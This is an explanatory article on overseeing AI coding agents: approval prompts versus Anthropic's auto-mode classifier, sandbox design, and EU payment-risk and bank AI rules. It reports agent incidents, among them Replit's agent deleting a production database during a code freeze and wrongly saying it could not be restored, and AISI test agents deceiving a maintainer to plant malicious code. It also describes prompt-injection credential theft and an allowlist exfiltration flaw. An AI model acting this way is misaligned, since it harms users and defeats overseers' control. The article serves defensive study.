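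The gain is small partly because the commands the classifier missed tended to look acceptable to testers too. Testers caught 6 of the classifier's 116 misses, but would have caught about 16 if they had spotted them at the same 13.6% rate as everything else. Human approval is therefore a weaker second layer than the separate catch rates imply.

The order of the checks matters even more. Suppose a company showed each blocked command to the same testers and ran it if they approved. If they behaved as they did in the study, they would reverse most of the classifier's blocks, and only 137 of the 1,053 commands would be stopped. People would presumably look harder at a command that came with a warning, but this is still a good reason not to let a busy user override a block with one click.

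In auto mode, a user can clear some blocks in conversation by specifically approving the blocked action. According to Anthropic, the user has to name the branch the agent may overwrite, not just give general permission to overwrite branches. Each approval normally covers one action, and other blocks stay in place whatever the user writes.

### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic commissioned the study and had a commercial interest in the result. According to Vorwerck, Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than it did under the old default, which makes the product more useful and gives customers reason to use it more. The programmer Simon Willison accepts that constant prompts don't produce safe behaviour, but in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) he points out that the classifier still missed 11% of the commands, and he wants more independent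 confirmation of Anthropic's safety claims.

The testers were paid by a research firm to work in a disposable environment, so they had much less reason to read the prompt than a developer whose own database is at risk. But they also knew they were being evaluated, which should have made them more careful. It is hard to say which effect was larger, and I would not expect either to raise 13.6% to 89%.

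The planted commands may also have been easier for the classifier to catch than real mistakes. They were clearly dangerous, and they probably had little to do with the developer's request because they replaced whatever the agent had proposed. Real mistakes usually look like a sensible next step, and the March version of the classifier missed 17% of them.

The study also measured only how many of the 1,053 commands each side caught. A check that blocked every command would have caught them all, and Anthropic gives no false-alarm rate for either side in this test. The 0.4% false-alarm rate from March is partial evidence, but it comes from different actions and an earlier version of the product.

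None of this justifies manual approval as most people practise it, but the comparison is weaker evidence about careful reviewers. In March, Anthropic wrote that moving to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who examines every action properly.

### Experiments in which people did better

Catch rates were much higher in two smaller experiments. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026), 80 volunteers were asked to approve or refuse an office agent's actions, such as sending documents. Each made 12 decisions using one of four types of prompt, and half of the requests were unsafe.

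| What the prompt showed | Unsafe requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

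Even with the plainest prompt, these volunteers caught 45% of the unsafe requests, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. Their only task was to review requests for about 20 minutes, and half of the requests were unsafe. A developer who sees one dangerous command in a thousand has far less reason to stay alert, so Anthropic's set-up is closer to ordinary work.

The experiment is more useful as evidence about prompts. Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. The effect of the last step, from the log to the consequence, is uncertain because the range of plausible effects includes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analysis in advance and describe it as exploratory. Better prompts also take twice as long to read. At 33 seconds each, a hundred prompts would take 55 minutes, which is more than people will spend on routine commands.

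*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a study in which 113 people without software backgrounds supervised a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved each action, a second relied on an automated reviewer, and a third wrote standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of consequence, such as spending money.

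The rules blocked the least overreach, 20.1 percentage points less than approval of each action and 14.5 points less than the automated reviewer. This was because people hesitated to commit themselves. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved most of the actions they were asked about. People approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through in this group.

In Yan's figures, human approval of each action also did about 6 points better than the automated reviewer, the reverse of Anthropic's result. The automated reviewer was different, and people had only 18 decisions to make, so this doesn't overturn the larger study. But it suggests that a person can do as well as a model when there are few actions to review and they are familiar.

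### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic also studied real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had already flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to let it analyse their data. A model graded each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested. Serious harm meant harm at least as severe as deleting rows from a live database.

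These are shares of flagged sessions, so they don't give the risk of an ordinary session. If each mode had 100,000 sessions and the pipeline flagged 1,000 manual ones and 3,000 auto mode ones, there would be 63 harmful sessions in manual mode and 72 in auto mode, so auto mode would be slightly worse. If the pipeline flagged 1,000 in each mode, auto mode would be much better, with 24 harmful sessions against 63. Anthropic did not publish the numbers needed to tell which case is closer to the truth.

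Users also choose their mode, and Anthropic advises them to review high-stakes work themselves. Those who follow this advice will put their most dangerous sessions in the manual group, which could then show more serious harm even if manual review were as effective as auto mode. The comparison is consistent with auto mode being safer, but a trial that assigned modes at random would give much stronger evidence.

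### Attacks and ambiguous requests

Anthropic also hired outside firms to attack the system. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of coding sessions. After Anthropic used the results to strengthen the classifier, its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier improved even on attacks that Anthropic had never seen, so it had not merely learned the examples.

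Another firm, Trajectory Labs, tested 72 scenarios in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. It ran each scenario ten times on each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none of the 720 attempts per model succeeded. This is a good result for the whole system, but it provides little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the models resisted nearly all the attacks even without auto mode. In those runs, an average of only 0.09% of attacks succeeded, or about two in 2,160 attempts.

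Auto mode has had more trouble with ordinary requests whose limits are unclear. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, auto mode missed 81.0% of the actions that went beyond the user's authority.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran the same tasks in November on a newer version of Claude Code and on two competing products. Claude Code's check blocked 11 of 24 out-of-bounds actions (46%) and 19 of 52 legitimate ones (37%), a difference small enough to be due to chance. The competitors approved 80% and 93% of their own agents' out-of-bounds actions, compared with 54% for Claude Code.

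Most of these errors occurred because the user's limits were unstated. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 out-of-bounds actions broke a limit that appeared neither in the user's request nor in anything the agent had read. For example, a user might ask an agent to remove old test files but mean only their own. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limit and resubmitted the same actions, Claude Code's miss rate fell from 67% to 8%, and its false-alarm rate from 42% to 2%. (The starting figures differ from those above because the classifier does not always give the same answer twice.) When the agents repeated the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs.

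Switching to a stronger checking model brought no comparable gain. Clear instructions are easier to provide than a better classifier, although the experiment somewhat overstates their benefit. Yang and colleagues took the limits from the answer key, so each sentence was complete and correct, whereas a real user may not think of the limit that matters.

Here the user approving the command knows whose files they meant, even if they never wrote it down. Anthropic's study could not show this advantage, because a tester looking at a plainly dangerous command did not need such knowledge. Human approval may therefore be worth more when the danger comes from a misunderstanding, provided that the approval prompt shows whose files the agent is about to delete.

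### The approvals that remain

Anthropic does not recommend auto mode for everything. Its documentation warns that the mode "does not guarantee safety", and in August Anthropic still advised users to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. (Production systems are the live ones that customers depend on.)

Some customers already work this way. According to Vorwerck, Chad Kunsman, an engineer at Gusto, turns off auto mode when a session can change production infrastructure, and checks each of those calls by hand. Kai Zhou at Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, uses auto mode for all his own coding but returns to manual review when the agent comments on colleagues' work. Evan Magnussen at Garner Health has configured auto mode not to approve messages to other people. Anthropic picked these customers to promote the product, so their practices may not be typical.

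Asking people to review only a few important actions should also make them better reviewers, since someone who sees five prompts a day can spend 33 seconds on each. Nobody has yet measured how well Claude Code's users review commands under these conditions.

Another option is to have people approve the plan and leave the individual commands to the classifier. The 39% rejection rate shows that users engage with plans, and a plan is the natural place to state the limits that Yang and colleagues found missing. But users who engage with a plan may still not judge it independently. In Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code, which the researchers had randomly assigned to favour one option. The analysts chose the option it favoured 86% of the time. This looks like automation bias, which may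 also affect people who approve plans, because the agent has already framed the choice.

Given the remaining misses, Willison instead wants to run agents where they have no access to data or tools that could do harm, so that less depends on a person or model recognising a dangerous command in time.

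## Sandboxes, and three cases in which an agent reached live systems

Willison's alternative is to keep everything dangerous out of the agent's reach, which takes several barriers. Suppose the shop's developer asks a coding agent to fix the page where customers request refunds. The agent needs the page's source code, a way to run tests and perhaps a few software packages from the internet. A sandbox should keep it away from the customer database, the developer's passwords and the payment system, which it doesn't need for this task.

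### How a sandbox is built

The developer chooses a folder, called the workspace, and the operating system blocks the agent from changing files outside it. Some products offer finer limits. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, users of Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, can make a folder read-only, allow changes, or allow changes but not deletions. An allowed folder may contain a link to a file outside it, so the software must find where the link leads before checking permission.

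The agent's network access needs a separate limit. An allowlist names the destinations the agent may contact, and a gateway blocks all others and logs each connection. For the refund page, the list might contain one package library and the shop's test server.

Each address on an allowlist gives an agent access to every function available at that address. Anthropic reached this conclusion after an outsider reported a flaw in Cowork, which has to contact Anthropic's servers to work. Hidden instructions in a file could make the agent upload a user's other documents to an attacker's account on those servers, and the gateway let the traffic through because the address was on the allowlist. The gateway now accepts only requests that carry the session's own token.

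Operators can also run the agent on a disposable machine. A container separates a program from others on the same computer, but they usually share the core of the operating system. A virtual machine has its own operating system, so it isolates the agent better but takes longer to start. When Claude runs code on Anthropic's chat website, it works in a container whose files disappear after the session, so it can't leave altered settings or hidden instructions there for the next session.

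Finally, the operator limits the agent's credentials. Cowork keeps the user's passwords outside the virtual machine, so the agent cannot leak them. It gives the machine a token for one session, with fewer permissions than the user's own login. If something goes wrong, revoking the token leaves the user's own access intact.

These limits still apply when the user has been fooled. In February 2026, a researcher at Anthropic tested the company's defences by emailing an employee instructions to paste into Claude Code. Most looked like routine set-up work, but one step sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude completed the theft in 24 of 25 attempts. A classifier that looks for actions the user did not request has little to detect here, because the user made the request. Blocking access to either the credentials file or the outside address would have prevented the theft.

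Sandboxes also have flaws. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three flaws in which Claude Code processed a project's settings before asking whether the user trusted the project, so a hostile project could run commands before the user had agreed to anything. Anthropic fixed them by delaying the processing until after the user has agreed to trust the project. In its experience, well-established isolation software has been reliable, while the newer parts it wrote itself have been more likely to fail.

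### The settings in Codex and Claude Code

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has two separate settings. The sandbox mode determines what the agent can technically do, and the approval policy determines when it must stop and ask. The table compares Codex and Claude Code as their makers described them in mid-2026, and includes the later change to Claude Code's default approvals.

| | Codex | Claude Code |
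|---|---|---|
| Files | In the usual local mode, reads files and edits only the workspace | With the sandbox on, commands can read files but write only in the workspace |
| Network | Off by default | Off by default inside the sandbox |
| Requests to go further | Codex asks, unless the user has chosen "never" | Claude Code asks, or auto mode's classifier decides |
| Reviewer | The user by default, or a reviewer agent | The classifier by default, or the user |
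| Loosest setting | No sandbox and no approval prompts | A mode that skips almost all approval prompts |

Codex also has a read-only mode, in which it needs approval to edit a file or run a command. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* states that the operating system enforces the local sandbox. In the cloud version, Codex works in a container that OpenAI manages. Before the agent starts work, a set-up phase can use the network to install the packages the task needs.

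Claude Code's built-in sandbox restricts shell commands, but Anthropic warns that the product's file-editing tools, its connections to outside tools and its hooks (commands that run automatically at set points) still run directly on the user's computer. To confine everything, a user has to run the whole program in a container or virtual machine.

In both Claude Code and Codex, an approval can let an action go beyond the sandbox, so the sandbox's limits depend partly on the reviewer. In Claude Code, a process outside the sandbox determines whether each command has to run inside it, and a tired user can approve a command by mistake. An organisation can remove the least restrictive options. OpenAI, for example, lets its own staff use only Codex's read-only and workspace modes. OpenAI's network policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

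### How far sandboxing cut approval prompts

Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025), which introduced the sandbox that October, reported that sandboxing had reduced permission prompts by 84% in internal use. A developer who used to answer 100 prompts would now answer 16. Since Anthropic's paid testers did worst after 50 or more prompts, a reduction of this size could keep many users below that number.

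Sandboxing also changes which commands people see. If one of the 100 prompts concerned a dangerous command that needed access outside the sandbox, it would now be one of 16, so each prompt a person reviewed would be about six times as likely to be the dangerous one.

But the 84% figure measures the drop in prompts, not in accidents. Some commands that now run without a prompt can still do damage inside the workspace, such as deleting a week of unsaved changes. The figure also comes from Anthropic's own staff, whose work may suit the sandbox unusually well. A team that constantly needs outside services would see a smaller drop in prompts.

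### Replit and the deleted database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, who runs a software founders' community called SaaStr, was building an application with the coding agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without his permission. The agent still deleted the application's production database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies, and then told him that the data could not be restored. Lemkin described the episode on the social network X as it unfolded.

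The agent had write access to the live database while it was still developing the application. Only an instruction protected the data, and the agent could disobey it.

Lemkin recovered the data with the restore function, which the agent had told him would not work. The lasting harm was therefore small, although another user might have believed the agent and given up. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on X and called it unacceptable. Replit began automatically separating development and production databases, and Masad promised a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

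Separating the databases is the more important fix, because it works even when the agent ignores an instruction. The planning mode also helps, since a user who only wants advice no longer has to rely on the agent not to act.

### Kiro and the Amazon Web Services disruption

In December 2025, a disruption affected AWS Cost Explorer, which shows customers what they spend on Amazon's cloud. The Financial Times reported in February 2026 that it lasted 13 hours and began after engineers let Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, make changes. According to the newspaper's sources, the agent chose to delete and rebuild an environment. The engineers would normally have needed a second person's approval, but did not in this case.

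Amazon disputed this account in a public reply. It attributed the disruption to user error, specifically a role with misconfigured permissions, and argued that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It added that the disruption affected only one service, in one of AWS's two regions in mainland China, and that no customer had contacted Amazon about it.

The two accounts are compatible on the main point, which is that the agent used an engineer's overly broad permissions. Amazon is right that a person with the same role could have deleted the environment, but an engineer who knew the service was live might have looked for a smaller repair instead. The public record does not contain enough information to tell.

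Amazon's fixes included mandatory peer review before someone gets access to production systems, the access that made the mistake possible. These reviews should be needed far less often than approvals for commands, so they limit approval fatigue.

### The AI Security Institute's test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) is a government body that tests advanced AI models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its staff ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times in July 2026 with seven models. Virtual machines isolated the agents from AISI's other systems. The staff left internet access on so that agents could download tools, and switched off the filters that developers use to block cyberattacks.

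In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 actions against real people and organisations. In the most serious case, an agent running Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and used false identities to press a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, though a few actions had limited effects outside the test.

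Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2 in a single run. By subtraction, Mythos 5 went out of bounds in 9 of its 43 runs, or about one in five, compared with 1 in 35 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The runs were not independent, because one agent left public messages that later agents found and used, so one in five is a poor estimate of how often Mythos 5 would behave this way in a fresh test.

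The activity lasted from July 25 to July 28, when general security monitoring flagged unusual data leaving a test machine. Staff stopped every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alert. Nobody had been watching the agents' actions in real time, and no technical barrier kept the agents from contacting strangers. AISI acknowledges that in several cases the outcome depended on a vigilant person.

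AISI does not count this as a sandbox escape, since no agent tried to break out of its virtual machine. The sandbox protected AISI from the agents, but it did not protect the public.

Some runs also had a faulty task description, which led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. This doesn't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also went out of bounds in runs with correct instructions. Nobody had told them to avoid deceiving people or to use the internet only for downloads.

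At first, the staff were not sure when the agent understood that its actions were real. In October, AISI published a follow-up on why Mythos 5 had pursued the attack. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) reports that Anthropic judged the model's conduct severe.

AISI is now adding detailed network controls, which it already used in its other evaluations, and monitoring that can block actions during a run. Staff must justify internet access each time and check that the agent can solve the task by the intended route. AISI is also auditing past tests for similar behaviour.

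### A sandbox that was open by mistake

At AISI, the internet access was intentional. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real companies' systems. An outside partner had built the tests and told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

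The search for these cases shows how hard it is to monitor agents after the fact. Anthropic found three incidents by scanning about 141,000 AI agent transcripts. In August, staff found a fourth incident, dating from January, in a set of transcripts the scan had missed. Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts. A first pass flagged 9.2 million for Claude to review. One person working full time would need nearly 400 years to read that many at five minutes each. The search found no further incidents as serious.

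### What the October 2026 key practices define

Johnson (2026) reports in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems* that the federal guidance followed a summer in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta all disclosed that models had escaped test environments and hacked real organisations. The agencies wrote the guidance mainly for developers and testers of agents, but some of its practices may also suit companies that deploy them.

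NIST, NSA and CISA define a control incident as one in which an agent takes a significant action that nobody directed and that compromises a policy or safeguard the operator set to limit the task or keep people in charge. The policy can be implicit, and the incident need not affect outsiders.

By this definition, AISI's case is a control incident even though nobody had told the agents to leave strangers alone. Replit's case also qualifies, because the agent broke an explicit freeze. Kiro's case is less clear. It probably counts if the engineer asked for a repair and the agent decided by itself to delete the environment, but not if the engineer asked for the deletion.

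NSA's press release (2026) describes control incidents more narrowly than the guidance does, as significant actions "with real-world impacts" outside the user's intent. An operator who relied on the press release might ignore an agent that disabled its own monitoring but harmed nobody, though the guidance's definition would cover it.

A near-miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident but did not become one. For example, the shop might discover that for a week its coding agent had been able to delete the customer database but had never tried. Recording near-misses lets an operator fix a permission before it causes harm.

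The agencies treat an action as instructed even if an attacker planted the instruction. The theft of documents through Cowork's allowlist would therefore be a cybersecurity incident and not primarily a control incident. Operators need to track both because the same loose permission can lead to either.

### The five stages

The ten practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. Most of the measures on sandboxing belong to preparation.

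Operators should apply least privilege. Where possible, they should use single-use infrastructure, meaning machines discarded after one task, and limit communication between agents to intended channels. They should also restrict network access, preferably with a strict allowlist, and send any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. The agencies tell operators to expect agents to frequently find and exploit mistakes in these controls.

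Preparation also includes a way to block or terminate an agent quickly, and a written policy for responding to particular events. The policy should include automatic enforcement, because an agent can do a great deal of damage while staff look for the right person to call.

Detection means monitoring for unexpected activity and checking that the monitors work. According to Johnson, the guidance warns against relying only on AI systems to restrain other AI systems. Chris Painter, president of the testing organisation METR, told Congress in October that companies do almost exactly that because they have too much data for people to read. The size of Anthropic's search supports his explanation. A practical compromise is to have software scan all the data and have people test the software with planted incidents.

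In the response stage, staff preserve evidence and shut down the activity. Using single-use machines can make it harder to preserve evidence, since discarding a machine may destroy the record of what the agent did. The shop should copy the logs somewhere the agent can't reach before deleting anything.

During recovery, staff must verify and strengthen the containment before the agent resumes work. Johnson notes that the agencies also want executives to hear about the risks and then take part in decisions to pause or restart a project. The organisation should also coordinate with the people affected, notify the government and share information publicly. AISI did much of this in July. It notified GitHub, which hosted the open-source project, helped to remove what the agents had left there and published its account.

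### Which measures would have applied

The guidance came out after all three cases, so this comparison has the benefit of hindsight.

| Measure | Replit | Kiro | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Least privilege | Yes: no write access to the live database | Yes: a role with narrower permissions | Partly: access to downloads but not to messaging |
| Single-use infrastructure | Partly: a disposable copy of the database | Probably not | Little: agents left messages on a public website |
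| Network allowlist | Only if it excluded the live database | Probably not: the agent had a legitimate route to the environment | Yes: only the sites that supplied tools |
| Rapid shutdown | Little: a deletion can finish before anyone reacts | Little, for the same reason | Yes, but only once someone noticed |
| Severity scoring | Only after the deletion | Only after the disruption | Only after the alert |

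Least privilege is the only measure that would have helped substantially in both the Replit and Kiro cases, because the agent already had permission to do the damage. It would have helped less in the AISI case, because the agents needed something from the internet. An allowlist was the better tool there, but a site that supplies software may also let visitors post messages, so the gateway would have had to distinguish downloading from posting.

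The value of a rapid shutdown depends on how long the harm takes. AISI's staff needed only an hour to stop the agents once they had the alert, but the agents had been active for about three days. Live monitoring could have saved days, far more than the minutes a faster shutdown would have saved.

Severity scoring helps staff decide how urgently to respond and whom to involve, but it does not prevent incidents by itself. The agencies ask each organisation to set its own criteria and suggest considering what the agent did and how badly it affected any systems. They list a shared severity score as future work, and NIST separately plans to update its general guidance on responding to cybersecurity incidents.

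The three cases show why a shared score would be difficult to design. Kiro's case probably did the most damage, because a service stopped working for hours, and AISI's did the least. But AISI's case involved easily the worst conduct, because an agent deceived strangers to get harmful code accepted. An organisation that scored only damage would have given its lowest priority to the case that most needed investigation.

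### What a sandbox costs

The simplest way to prevent all three cases would have been to give the agents no access to live systems or the internet. But then Kiro could not have repaired a live service, and AISI would have learned less about what a capable attacker might do with these models.

Anthropic's products show the same trade-off. The container on its chat website keeps the possible damage very small, but the agent there can't work on files on the user's computer. Cowork can. Its first version ran the whole agent inside a virtual machine, so the product stopped working if the machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program out of the virtual machine, so that it could still answer the user, and kept only the execution of the agent's code inside. It also moved out the connections to local tools, partly because some of them needed databases on the user's computer.

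Isolation can weaken monitoring. Companies' security software could not monitor what Cowork was doing inside its virtual machine, because the barrier that contained the agent also blocked the software. Administrators can retrieve logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this is not the same as live monitoring.

The pressure to loosen the limits grows as agents become more useful. Anthropic's engineers write that a year earlier they would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service, and that such access is now routine. They defend the change because developers get more done. That benefit is real, but the wider access also means that a rare mistake can do more damage.

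An operator can sometimes keep most of the benefit by replacing the access instead of removing it. The shop's developer could give the agent a copy of the database with invented customers, which is enough to test a refund page. If the task needs real figures, such as an analysis of last month's refunds, the developer could give the agent a read-only credential. The agent then couldn't delete the records, but it could still leak them if the network were open.

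When an agent needs to change live data, a good backup can make the access worth the risk. Suppose this access saves the shop 120 dollars a month in staff time, and the agent has a 1 in 500 chance each month of deleting the database. If losing the data would cost 100,000 dollars, the expected loss is 200 dollars a month and the shop should refuse the access. If a tested backup cuts the cost of a deletion to 10,000 dollars, the expected loss falls to 20 dollars a month and the access is worth having. The backup has to be stored where the agent's credential doesn't work, or the same mistake could delete it too.

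## Scoring payments and tiering AI agents in banks

The 1 in 500 chance of a deleted database in the last example was a guess, and few operators of AI agents could replace it with a measurement. Payment companies can measure their failures, because most customers notice when money leaves their accounts. Since September 2019, European Union law has tied how often a payment company may skip a security check to those measurements.

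### How EU law scores a payment

When someone in the EU pays online, the payment provider, such as a bank or card processor, must normally apply strong customer authentication. The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of proof: something they know (such as a password), something they have (such as a phone) and a physical trait (such as a fingerprint). The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2018/389* (2018) sets out the details and exemptions. Article 18 exempts low-risk payments through what it calls transaction risk analysis. It does not mention AI, so a provider can use fixed rules or a trained model to assess risk.

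The provider may use the exemption only if its recent fraud rate is at or below the ceiling for a payment of that size. Credit transfers, which send money directly from one bank account to another, have lower ceilings than card payments.

| Largest payment | Fraud ceiling for cards | Fraud ceiling for credit transfers |
|---|---|---|
| 100 euros | 0.13% | 0.015% |
| 250 euros | 0.06% | 0.01% |
| 500 euros | 0.01% | 0.005% |

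The provider calculates the rate by dividing the value of its fraudulent remote payments by the value of all its remote payments of the same type over 90 days. It has to count fraud even if it later recovers the money.

Suppose a customer buys headphones online for 180 euros by card. Over the past 90 days the provider has handled 40 million euros of remote card payments, of which 20,000 euros were fraudulent. Its fraud rate is 20,000 ÷ 40,000,000, or 0.05%. This is below the 0.06% ceiling, so the provider may consider exempting payments of up to 250 euros, including this one.

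The provider must then score this payment, combining the customer's past spending, the payment history of the provider's users, the locations of the payer and the payee where available, and any departure from the customer's usual pattern. It also checks for malware, an unusual device and known fraud methods. If it finds nothing abnormal, the customer pays without further proof. If the order seems to come from a country where the customer has never used the card, the provider has to ask for authentication. A 900-euro laptop costs more than the highest limit, so it cannot qualify for this exemption.

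The ceilings fall as the amounts rise, which keeps the tolerated loss small. Multiplying each card ceiling by the largest payment it covers gives 13 cents, 15 cents and 5 cents. These figures only roughly estimate the expected loss, because the fraud rate is an average over all of a provider's remote card payments.

### How a provider loses the exemption

If fraud rises to 28,000 euros in the next quarter while the total stays at 40 million, the rate will be 0.07%, above the 0.06% ceiling for payments of up to 250 euros. The provider must then immediately report this to its regulator and describe how it will bring the rate down. If the rate is still above the ceiling in the following quarter, the provider must stop using the exemption for card payments between 100 and 250 euros, and buyers of those headphones will have to authenticate.

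The provider can still exempt payments of up to 100 euros, since 0.07% is well below 0.13%. It can regain the higher limit after one quarter at or below 0.06%, but must first show its regulator the evidence. It has a commercial reason to try, because some customers abandon a purchase when they have to complete an extra step.

This is much more specific than the NIST framework, which leaves both the threshold and the response to the operator. It also requires auditors to examine the provider's method, model and reported fraud rates every year. An external auditor must do this in the first year and at least every three years after that.

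However, a provider can keep the exemption despite a high fraud rate on exempt payments, because the rate used for the test covers payments with strong authentication as well as most exempt ones. In the first quarter of the example, the provider might have exempted 10 million euros of payments and lost 15,000 euros on them, a rate of 0.15%, which is above even the loosest ceiling. If it lost only 5,000 euros on the other 30 million, its overall rate would still be 0.05% and it would keep the exemption. Providers must record fraud separately for each exemption every quarter, so a regulator can discover this by asking for the figures, but a high rate on exempt payments does not automatically end the exemption.

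### Fraud with and without authentication

The *2025 Report on Payment Fraud*, from the European Banking Authority and the European Central Bank, covers the European Economic Area except Liechtenstein (that is, the EU, Iceland and Norway). Payment fraud there came to 4.2 billion euros in 2024, 17% more than in 2023 but only about 0.002% of the value of all payments.

| In 2024 | Card payments | Credit transfers |
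|---|---|---|
| Value of fraud | 1.3 billion euros | 2.5 billion euros |
| Fraud as a share of value | 0.033% | 0.001% |
| Average fraudulent payment | 76 euros | 2,155 euros |
| Fraud rate with strong authentication | Lower than without | Higher than without |
| Share of losses borne by customers | 38% | About 85% |

The EBA and ECB think credit transfers with strong authentication have a higher fraud rate probably because banks apply it to riskier or larger transfers. Such differences in risk also affect any simple comparison of checked and unchecked actions, including manual approval and auto mode in Claude Code.

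The EBA and ECB also found that card fraud rates were about seventeen times higher when the other party was outside the European Economic Area than for domestic payments. Strong authentication may not be required outside the area, so they take the difference as a sign that the requirement works. It probably does, but criminals may also favour foreign sellers for other reasons, such as the difficulty of getting money back from abroad.

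None of these figures isolates the effect of risk scoring. Card payments without strong authentication also include contactless purchases in shops and payments that a merchant starts, such as subscriptions. However, Cyprus Mail's *Cyprus maintains low payment fraud levels despite rising European risk* (2025) reports that providers widely used the scoring exemption for remote card payments, particularly in larger markets.

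The ceilings seem demanding. Fraud made up 0.091% of the value of remote card payments in 2024, compared with 0.007% for payments in person. A provider with the average remote rate could exempt only payments of up to 100 euros. The average includes payments to sellers outside the area, so a provider with mostly European business may find the ceilings easier to meet.

More recent national figures are mixed. Irish losses rose by more than a quarter in 2025, to 180 million euros, according to The Irish Times' *Central Bank records sharp jump in fraudulent payments to €180m* (2026). Austria's central bank, OeNB (2026), provisionally reports 50.8 million euros of fraud in the first half of 2026, down from 70 million in the previous six months but up from 45.2 million a year earlier. These are totals, so part of any rise may come from growth in electronic payments.

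### When the customer approves the fraud

In most card fraud, the criminal places the payment order, often with stolen card details. By contrast, 74% of the value of fraudulent credit transfers in 2024 came from cases in which a criminal manipulated the customer into paying, up from 65% in 2023. A caller might pretend to be from the customer's bank and persuade them to move their savings to a "safe" account.

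Strong authentication does little against this. For remote payments, the provider must show the customer the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee. The customer therefore sees an accurate description of the payment, approves it and still loses the money. As Payment Expert's *Credit transfer fraud losses hit 2.5bn* (2025) points out, authentication can confirm who is starting a payment but not whether someone has tricked them.

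Human approval can fail because the approver has been deceived, and better prompts and shorter queues would not fully fix this. A customer targeted by a scam has only one request to consider and every reason to care about it, but the criminal has deceived them into thinking the payment is sensible. An employee who approves an agent's actions is in a similar position if the agent's explanation is wrong. A bank can sometimes judge a payment better than its customer because it has other evidence, such as payments from three earlier victims into the same account.

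Whether a bank uses that evidence depends partly on who bears the loss. Suppose a bank holds suspicious transfers for review, 1 in 100 of them is fraudulent, and each review costs 4 euros in staff time. If the reviewer catches half the frauds, and each is worth the average 2,155 euros, a review prevents 10.78 euros of fraud on average. But customers bear about 85% of these losses, so the bank itself saves at most 1.62 euros per review. Since that is less than the 4 euros it spends, a bank that counted only its own money would not review the transfers.

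The EU's new Payment Services Regulation would change that calculation. Under the terms that the European Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed in November 2025, a bank would have to refund a customer tricked by a criminal posing as the bank, if the customer reports the fraud to the police and the bank. Banks would also be liable if they lack adequate measures to prevent fraud. An online platform may have to compensate a bank that has refunded a victim, if the platform knew about the fraudulent content and failed to remove it. Technical standards would still set the detailed conditions for skipping authentication, including the ceilings.

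Part of the banking industry thinks too much of the burden falls on banks. International Banker's *Digital Fraud* (2026) objects that people often expect banks to compensate victims of frauds that began outside the banks' control, and calls for clear responsibility across the digital economy. The platform rule partly meets this objection. Refunds could also make some customers less careful, although few people would knowingly risk their savings in the hope of a refund.

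### The OCC's framework for AI in banks

A payment provider can score a card payment using a few facts about it and years of results from past payments. Banks now use AI agents for work with no such history. Until late 2026, American banks had little specific guidance on these agents. The law firm Orrick (2026) notes that the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation had recently revised their guidance on managing model risk but explicitly excluded generative and agentic AI.

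The OCC partly fills this gap with a framework for its examiners, published in November 2026. The framework groups sixteen components into six pillars: purpose, risk, control, oversight, resilience and assurance. It covers uses such as lending decisions, payments, fraud detection and customer service.

The OCC's comparison of a simple rule-following payment agent with an advanced drafting model shows why consequences matter more than sophistication. Suppose the agent tops up a bank's account at another bank whenever the balance falls below $1 million. The rule is easy to understand, but if an employee types an extra zero in the threshold, the agent could send $9 million too much before morning. Nobody can fully explain how the drafting model works, but an employee can delete a false sentence it writes.

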